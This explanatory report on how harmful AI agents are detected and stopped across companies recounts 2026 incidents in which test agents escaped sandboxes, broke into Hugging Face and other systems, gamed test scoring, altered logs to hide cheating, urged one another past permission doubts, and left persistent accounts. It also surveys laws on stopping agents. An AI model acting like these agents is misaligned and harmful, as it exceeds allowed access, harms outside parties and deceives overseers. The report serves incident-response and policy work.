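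By late 2026 the industry had adopted parts of these proposals. MCP requests can carry trace numbers, A2A has agent cards, and at least one major agent signs its web requests. The earlier *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers linking an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. No shared system of that kind appears to be in wide use.

### What developers disclose

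Before buying an agent, a retailer would want to know how to stop it and what records it keeps. For many products, public documents don't include this information. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 45 features of each agent, including eight about safety, evaluation and social impact. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries covering those eight features.

| Finding in the index | Agents, out of 30 |
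|---|---|
| Document a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Run autonomously but document no way to stop | 4 |
| Show detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Offer no monitoring of use, or only warn about usage limits | 12 |
| Have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable browser label and internet addresses | 7 |
| Use a label like that of the Chrome browser and a home or local internet address | 6 |

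The four agents with no documented way to stop them are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office work. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents or withdraw the whole deployment, but not stop just one agent. A retailer using one of these platforms might have to shut down its inventory agent to stop its refund agent. Users of two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from Browser Use, couldn't easily intervene before the task finished.

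Disclosure varied widely between products. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one. The business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. This matters because the business platforms are the most likely to start work without a person present, for example when an email arrives.

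An empty entry in the index doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Staufer and colleagues read documents and tried some demonstrations but ran no experiments on the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. Khan's tests of frameworks showed that a documented stop may not work as its name suggests. The index still matters to buyers, who have to work from the same documents.

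It also found that a company selling an agent may know little about how the agent works in practice. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses assemble agents from templates and supplies the model automatically. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model, so each sees only its own contribution to the agent's behaviour.

The index appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and no later edition seems to have followed. Some entries are probably out of date, because agents change quickly and a company can add a stop button or a signature in a single update.

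### Shared logs against privacy

A complete log shared among all the companies would make a wrongful refund much easier to find. But it would also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and perhaps the retailer's rules for approving refunds without inspection, which a fraudster could exploit. Software companies worry about exposing their code, and banks and law firms have legal duties of confidentiality. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some customers are bound by rules on who may see material such as privileged legal documents. If another company starts storing their data, they can also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts.

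AI companies reasonably reply that some dangers don't show up in a single exchange. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. A monitor that checks only the latest request might not flag it, because the order to stop came earlier. Anthropic adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without comparing an account's traffic over time.

In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI drew different conclusions from this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success". The rule covers the Fable and Mythos models on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models.

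OpenAI's and Anthropic's technical solutions have since become similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores the conversations and software looks for patterns across them. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. Anthropic's version, announced in September, lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys and sends warnings directly to their staff. By November, OpenAI listed its system among its retention options, and Anthropic was introducing its version in phases and temporarily allowing eligible customers to use Fable with zero retention.

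Sending the warning to the customer makes sense when the customer is a retailer with a faulty agent. The retailer's staff can check the warning against the warehouse's records, which the provider has never seen, and halt the refunds themselves. They need to be available, though, because the refunds will continue if a warning arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9.

Leaving conversation records with the customer makes much less sense if the customer is the attacker, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic uncovered that campaign by comparing accounts, and neither company's announcement explains how its software would compare conversations that different customers store separately. The risk may be modest while these arrangements go mainly to businesses the providers have approved, and both companies still check requests as they arrive. But it could grow if zero retention became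 the norm.

Agent IDs raise a different privacy problem, because they can identify people. Chan and colleagues point out that the timing and details of an agent's activity might reveal its user even if the ID contains no name. A government could force a company to hand over the list linking IDs to accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked IDs to find valuable targets. It suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and release them only under set conditions, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. Someone would still have to decide who may request an identity and how quickly the intermediary must answer, because one that takes a week would protect privacy but be too slow for an emergency.

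Much of this conflict is about the content of conversations, which companies often don't need to see to stop an agent in an emergency. To block the refund agent, the payment company needs the agent's token or ID and a reliable way to confirm that the instruction came from the retailer. To find the affected customers, the retailer needs a list of refunds with their status. Neither has to read the other's prompts or internal rules. A website owner needs a contact who can stop the agent, rather than the name of the person using it. Companies could routinely share this information and keep the conversations private.

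Working out why the agent went wrong requires the instruction and the reasoning, but that can usually wait until the agent has stopped. A company that suspects its own agent caused the harm may then have good reason to withhold its logs. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends. For that right to be useful, companies would also have to preserve the relevant logs as soon as somebody reported harm, since a log kept for only 30 days may be deleted before an investigator asks for it.

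## How incidents that cross companies are detected and stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI ran the models, the framework and the machines the agents started from, so it could have stopped the agents at any time, while Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after it had ended.

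Responding to an incident like this involves five stages: *detection* (noticing that something is wrong), *attribution* (working out whose agent is doing it), the *decision* to stop it, the *execution* of that decision, and the *notification* of everyone affected. A company can sometimes decide and act before it knows whose agent it is dealing with, as Hugging Face did.

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers what the agents did, but OpenAI's investigation of the incident and its planned fixes were outside the study's scope.

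### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service OpenAI had given them to install software.

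OpenAI had early signs of trouble in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others through that service and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

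Detection had therefore worked, and attribution was easy because the agents were OpenAI's own. The mistake was the decision not to stop the test immediately. That decision is understandable, because hacking tests are bound to set off security alarms, and a company that stopped every test at the first alarm would never finish one. As far as the responders knew, the scanning was also confined to OpenAI's own network. But no customer was waiting for the results, and staff could have rerun the test later. When a mistaken stop does so little harm, it seems better to stop first and investigate afterwards.

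A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service and it crashed. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had created an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The leaders of the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating through the service, or why that mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

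Stopping the run on 27 June might therefore only have delayed the break-in. OpenAI stopped the agents' activity on 5 July, but they got out again less than three days later because the repair fixed the flaws staff knew about and did not make the agents any less persistent in looking for others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material about the test. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

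Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run programs on dozens of its servers. They copied private code and five datasets of test material.

The agents also gave one another orders such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed. The orders to stop were a form of cooperative cancellation, and agents did not always obey them. One agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause, while a few agents refused to take part.

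The break-in took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, eventually flagged the intrusion by connecting several weak signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it connected them late because the individual alerts had too low a priority. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team cut their network access. By then the agents had been extracting data from Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours.

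Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July after these steps, stated that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack but that the company still did not know which model was behind it.

OpenAI's own settings may have stopped part of the attack a day before Hugging Face, unaware of this, stopped the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why. The runs may have reached a time limit set by OpenAI.

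Hugging Face's stop protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI was still running agents, and between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own research systems.

### How OpenAI found out

After reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. Either way, the companies were in touch before either knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

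At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in its research systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a secure store, took full control of a machine and created a new administrator account.

What the agents had set up remained after their runs were ended. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six programs that the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. One group of agents active on 19 July had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind.

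OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face in evidence it had preserved. The agents had been keeping files in somebody else's account on an outside storage service, and OpenAI's staff saved those files before having them removed. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in at the company. It had also found the same storage account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation.

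OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. If the companies had exchanged lists of suspicious accounts and addresses at their first contact, they might have made the connection about three days earlier. That depends on when Hugging Face found the server's address, which neither company has made clear. OpenAI had not yet found the storage account.

Shutting down the model took longer than ending the test. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too. The company was also still finding other victims more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 28 July update to its public disclosure, OpenAI (2026), lists four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used during the attack. In it, OpenAI promises to keep notifying the services' owners.

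### What Modal could see

One of those accounts belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. From 9 July the agents used that customer's application as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the customer had left the application open, which let anyone on the internet run code in it.

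Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* stresses that the agents never escaped the customer's container, the sealed-off space where the application ran, and that no other customer's work was affected. The company does not say when it noticed the agents or intervened.

Modal would have had trouble recognising the attack, because the application was meant to run code submitted by strangers and the agents were using it that way. Modal could see which customer owned the container and probably how much traffic left it. It would have needed a complaint from Hugging Face or a close look at its customer's data to learn that some of this traffic was an attack.

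Both Modal and its customer could have stopped this part of the attack. Modal could have shut down the container or cut off its network access. The customer could have required a login or limited which addresses the application could contact. Any of these steps would have deprived the agents of a base, but they might have found another, since they were also using ordinary public websites to pass messages and data.

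To Hugging Face, some of the attack appeared to come from Modal's machines. To trace it back to OpenAI, Hugging Face might have had to ask Modal, which would have had to ask its customer. Either could have refused or taken days to reply, and the customer's logs might not have contained an OpenAI address. This helps explain why the companies made the connection by comparing stolen credentials.

Modal's machines also held some of the best evidence. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the container during what it calls a "counter-intervention". It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. If Modal had deleted the container to stop the attack, Hugging Face might have lost most of that record.

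### An hour at the UK AI Security Institute

Another test went wrong days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the company's post on outside testing (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a set of hacking exercises using models from OpenAI and another lab. The agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute turned off the models' hacking safeguards and gave the agents real internet access to download tools, but did not specify how they could use that access.

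On 28 July the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. They eventually identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test.

Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a login token that the other lab's agent had left publicly visible, and registered accounts with outside internet companies. In the other, it exposed a server holding attack code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone outside connected to it.

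The remaining 17 events involved the other lab's models. OpenAI's post does not name that lab or describe what its models did.

The institute could stop the agents quickly because it ran both the agents and their machines. It knew whose agents they were and didn't need anyone's permission to end its own test. OpenAI presumably supplied the model's replies throughout, but it heard about the problem only on 3 August, six days after the institute had contained it. The delay did not prolong the activity, but for those six days OpenAI could not check whether the same model was doing similar things in other companies' tests.

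On 29 July Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, reported that agents had broken into a real website. Irregular had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and the fictional target in their exercise shared its name with a real site. Irregular paused the tests and notified the outsiders affected. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to hold back. To the website's owner, the break-in would have looked like an ordinary attack.

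### Where the time went

| Stage | OpenAI, from June | Hugging Face | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | After the agents had been inside for up to 58 hours | Three days after the tests began |
| Attribution | Easy for the activity on its own network; 20 July for the break-in | 20 July, with OpenAI's help | Not needed, because it ran the agents |
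| Decision | On 27 June, to let the run continue; on 19 July, to stop | To shut the agents out without knowing whose they were | To stop, within the hour |
| Execution | Began five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July; last known version of the model off on 29 July | Agents' last action on 13 July | Complete about an hour after detection |
| Notification | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The public on 16 July | OpenAI on 3 August |

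Most of OpenAI's delay came before it decided to stop anything. Twenty-two days passed between the June alert and the afternoon when staff began ending the runs. OpenAI has since described a central control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision. That system would have made little difference to the 22 days, but on 19 July it could have saved some of the five and a half hours, depending on how much of that time staff spent investigating.

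Better detection would have helped more. OpenAI had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident. An alert also does not stop a run if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened in June.

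Detection was the slowest stage of Hugging Face's response. The agents' few successful actions were hard to pick out among thousands of failed ones. Hugging Face's new alerts are meant to reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The institute also took longer to detect the problem than to stop it, although it is unclear how soon after 25 July the first of the 19 events happened.

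A retailer with a faulty refund agent would know whose agent was responsible. It would probably lose time noticing that kettles were missing, which might take days, and then waiting for the payment company and the warehouse to report what they had stopped.

### A contact who can act

The companies could contact one another in July, but they did not have someone on each side whose job was to compare evidence. OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face as a customer asking about its own data, so Hugging Face had no obvious reason to reply with a list of suspicious server addresses.

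A useful contact has to be able to look up an account or address and stop the work being done through it, at any hour. The contact also has to take reports from strangers, because the next victim may have no relationship with the company running the agent. The moderator of the German wiki that agents overran in May had nobody to call, and Hugging Face had nobody either until OpenAI got in touch.

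Companies may worry that an open reporting line would attract false reports, including from competitors who want an agent switched off. They can reduce this risk by checking each report against their own logs. A report that names an address, a time and an action takes a few minutes to confirm or rule out.

OpenAI has said it will review how it sets the conditions for stopping tests run by outsiders and how those testers notify it of incidents. Under a one-day reporting deadline, OpenAI would have heard about the institute's tests on the same day it heard from Irregular, 29 July.

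### Permission to stop before knowing whose agent it is

If Hugging Face had waited to find out who was attacking it, the agents could have had another week inside its systems. Few people would object to a company shutting an intruder out of its own servers, but the decision is harder when the stop affects somebody else. Hugging Face could have blocked all traffic from Modal, but that might have cut off Modal's honest customers too. Modal could have shut down its customer's application based on a complaint, but if the complaint had been wrong, the customer would have lost its service without good reason.

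The less a company knows about an incident, the smaller and more reversible its stop should be. Modal could have cut the application's outgoing connections while leaving its data in place, told the customer, and restored the connections within a few hours if nobody produced evidence of an attack. A retailer's contract could allow its payment company to hold an agent's refunds for two hours without proof, provided the payment company immediately called the retailer's contact. The time limit would also make the power harder to abuse against a competitor.

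Staff need the same kind of permission inside their own company. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If the rule had applied on 27 June, it would almost certainly have led responders to pause the run, since the scanning was real. But it is uncertain whether OpenAI would have classed scanning inside its own network as one of the most severe alerts.

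### Keeping the evidence

Deleting a container, storage account or hosted session can destroy the only record of where else the agent went. In July the most useful evidence was in places that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. OpenAI saved the outside storage account's files before removing them, which led directly to the discovery on 20 July. Pausing a machine and copying its disk takes longer than deleting the machine, but cutting its network connection first stops most of the harm in the meantime.

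An agent shouldn't be able to alter the log of its actions. To hide their cheating, some agents in the July tests worked out how to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different copies of the log, which is a good reason to keep a copy that agents can't reach.

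Investigators also need tools that work during an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Staff needed the results quickly to know which credentials to replace. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, according to noze.

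In this case, the providers' veto hindered the defenders, while the attacking agents ran with their safeguards turned off. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access to its models. A company that may need such access should arrange it beforehand, or keep an open-weight model ready, because a weekend attack would be over before a week-long approval process finished.

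### Rules for starting again

The restart on 7 July did more damage than the original decision to let the run continue, because the attack on Hugging Face came from tests that OpenAI launched after the restart. Staff had repaired the service, but they had not found out why the agents kept attacking it or checked whether the agents could get out another way. The people who approved the restart were also missing part of the history, including what another team had seen in May.

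OpenAI has since blocked ExploitGym completely, and it did not let less risky hacking tests resume automatically. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that staff reviewed paused work item by item before letting it continue, and that some of it remained paused in late August while OpenAI moved it to safer systems. The company is also writing down who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

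It makes sense for one person to pause a test and another to approve its restart. Anyone on call should be able to pause it, but the team waiting for its results has an interest in restarting it early. The person who approves the restart should have the records of earlier incidents and evidence that the repair works, preferably from somebody who has tried to make the repair fail.

When an incident has crossed company boundaries, the other companies should have a say in when the agent restarts. Suppose the retailer fixes its refund agent and restarts it. If the payment company still has a batch of old refunds on hold, it might release them as soon as the agent's token works again. If the warehouse agent has kept the old tasks, it might book the same couriers twice. The retailer should first confirm with both that they have cleared the old work, then restart the agent with a low limit on refunds.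 Its staff can raise the limit once a day's refunds match the kettles received at the warehouse.

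## Who the law empowers or obliges to stop an agent

When Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it relied on its own defences and not on any law about stopping AI. Few such laws exist, and most apply to the company that built an AI system or the business that uses it. They rarely cover the companies whose tools carry out the system's actions.

### The EU AI Act and the refund agent

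Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, most duties to stop a system apply only to "high-risk" uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Refunding kettles is probably not high-risk, so these duties would not apply to the retailer's agent even if it paid out thousands of pounds by mistake.

If the retailer also has the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the high-risk rules would probably apply, because this is a form of credit assessment. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that supplies an AI system under its own name or builds one for its own use. This may be a different company from the one that runs the model. The retailer assembled its own agent, so it is probably both provider and deployer.

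| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Build in a stop button or a similar procedure | Work that other companies have accepted |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall an agent that breaks the Act's rules | Payments already in a queue |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, access and help needed to comply | Everything, since the article doesn't deal with stopping |
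| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities | Tasks handed to other companies' agents |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident, normally within 15 days | Everything, since a report stops nothing |
| 79 | National market surveillance authority | Order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the agent | The agent itself, until the deadline |

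Article 14 requires a button that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state or give any public authority the right to press the button. If the retailer halts the agent after it has signed a customer up to pay for an oven in instalments but before it has told the warehouse to send it, the customer owes money for an oven that is not being delivered. Perez points out that whether a halt is safe depends on where in the chain somebody stopped the agent and what they preserved.

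Under article 26, the retailer has to judge for itself when to suspend the agent because of a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the agent turned down customers with foreign names, the retailer would have to suspend it. The article would not apply if the agent lost the retailer money by lending too freely.

The remaining deadlines are long for software that acts in seconds. The 15-day limit for reporting a serious incident drops to ten days after a death and to two in some cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. At one credit decision a minute, the agent could make 21,600 decisions in 15 days. An authority that finds a breach can give the operator up to 15 working days to act, and can restrict or prohibit the system if the operator does nothing. Article 79 also covers systems that are not high-risk, so an authority could in principle use it against the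 original refund agent, but a wrongful £40 refund poses little threat to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 25 can also give one company the duty to stop an agent while another has the ability to do so. If the retailer had bought a hosted refund agent from a vendor and then used it for credit decisions, the retailer would take over the provider's duties, but the vendor would still run the agent's loop. The vendor would owe the retailer information and "reasonably expected technical access", mainly so that the retailer could show that the agent met the Act's requirements.

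### The companies the Act leaves out

The payment company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the retailer's agent, but as a tool supplier it might have to sign a written agreement with the retailer under article 25. Perez notes that the article does not specify what the parties owe each other when somebody has to stop the system. The payment company could therefore comply with the agreement and still let queued refunds go through.

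These articles do not require the identity provider to revoke the agent's tokens or the cloud company to shut down the agent's machine. The warehouse company also deploys an agent, but any duties it has concern its own agent, not the retailer's.

Regulators can act more easily against the model provider. Under article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This would be a drastic way to stop one retailer's agent, because it would affect everyone else who uses the model.

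### When the EU rules apply

The duties to build a stop button and to suspend a risky agent are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

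Articles 73 and 79 are in a different chapter, which apparently still takes effect on the general start date of 2 August 2026. They will probably matter more once the high-risk rules begin, because until then authorities will have few breaches to act on.

Anyone building a stop button now has little official guidance. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These could help the retailer decide whether offering instalments brings its agent under the rules.

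A voluntary EU code for makers of general-purpose models deals more directly with loss of control. Its signatories must assess the risk that humans will lose the ability to direct or shut down a model. Each signatory decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable, and must restrict or withdraw the model if it decides they are not.

### Incident reports in California and New York

Perez found no American AI law that lets an official halt a running system. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of an export control order. An executive order from the previous week set out a plan for voluntary government access to new models before release, but expressly did not create a licensing system.

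California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require the developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours when the current version of its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model, or ensures that it has staff who know how to respond to the report.

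The reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both laws exclude deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion could be hard to apply to a case like OpenAI's July break-in. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking but did not ask the agents to escape or to attack Hugging Face. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies, and a regulator could argue that it ended when the agents left the test environment.

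The retailer would have nothing to report under either law, because it doesn't develop advanced models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House bill *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let an official order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced it in July 2026 with support from both parties. It would cover companies that sell access to an AI system, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and run a system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

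Each company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model's output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
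- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

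The power to suspend one account or pattern of use would let an official stop a dangerous agent without taking the model away from everyone. But the bill covers only one part of most agents. An order could cut off the model behind the refund agent, while the payment company and the warehouse would continue the work they had accepted. The bill would not cover a retailer running an open-weight model for its own use.

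The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Since the July break-in began in a structured test, OpenAI could have argued that the Secretary had no power over it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which would support the opposite argument, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the ambiguity by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

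Hall reported on 15 September that the bill was still in committee (*What even is an AI kill switch?*), and Perez listed it as not enacted in early October. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more House bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards agency write guidance on controlling agents. Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other, the AI Emergency Button Act.

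### Korea, Vietnam and Singapore

Under a 2020 South Korean law, the head of any central government agency can ask a company that develops, uses or provides AI services to shut them down to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The law covers deployers as well as developers, so it is broader than the American bill in that respect.

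However, the Korean government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company might therefore receive a binding request to use a function it doesn't have. The law also doesn't specify which agency should act first or which company it should ask.

According to Perez, Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns these duties more completely than any other country's. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and deployers and users must report the incident and help with the repair. Government agencies can also order a suspension. As of July 2026, Singapore had a framework for agentic AI but no binding AI statute, so the framework obliged nobody to stop an agent.

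### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that lawmakers think too much about the switch and too little about the people around it. A law on stopping has to settle four questions, which the simplest stop, an escalator's red button, helps to illustrate:

| Question | Perez's term | Escalator | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can somebody stop? | Technical affordances | The whole machine, immediately | The loop, a token or the next payment, each in a different place |
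| Who may stop it? | Interruption authority | Anyone present | Each company, for its own part |
| What evidence is enough? | Epistemic triggers | A danger that people can see | Records showing that the kettle never arrived |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Epistemic standing | Anyone's | Mainly the retailer's, even if a warehouse worker notices first |

Even an escalator's stop button can fail to help, because people may not press it. In February 2026 a man became trapped on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

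Training doesn't guarantee that people will act either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but do so only about 3% of the time. Companies also have reason to hesitate, because stopping a product costs money and may help a competitor. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that these incentives would discourage companies from using a kill switch even if one were trivial to build. A law that requires a way to stop an agent therefore needs a clear rule about when to use it.

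### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez examined forty AI laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. One of the seven, a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels.

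Only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws deal with stopping a system while it runs. None of the forty laws provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, and none covers the servers an agent runs on, their chips or their power supply.

The survey probably understates what governments can do, because it leaves out general laws that apply to AI, such as those on vehicles or employment. The June export control, for example, was not an AI law. Courts and regulators have also used their ordinary powers to stop AI systems.

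### What stopped AI in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anybody stops harmful AI, Perez used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the method, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

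| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted a harm in progress. By that measure, nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents, though some of these systems were withdrawn afterwards. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping centre, and the centre took its robots out of service within days. The incident counts as having no stop because the harm was already complete.

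The database also contains few successes. If an employee pauses the refund agent after two wrong payments, nobody is likely to report it, whereas a deepfake of a politician makes the news. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and nobody knows what share of all AI failures the database captures. The 80% therefore describes reported harms and can't be used as the failure rate of stop buttons.

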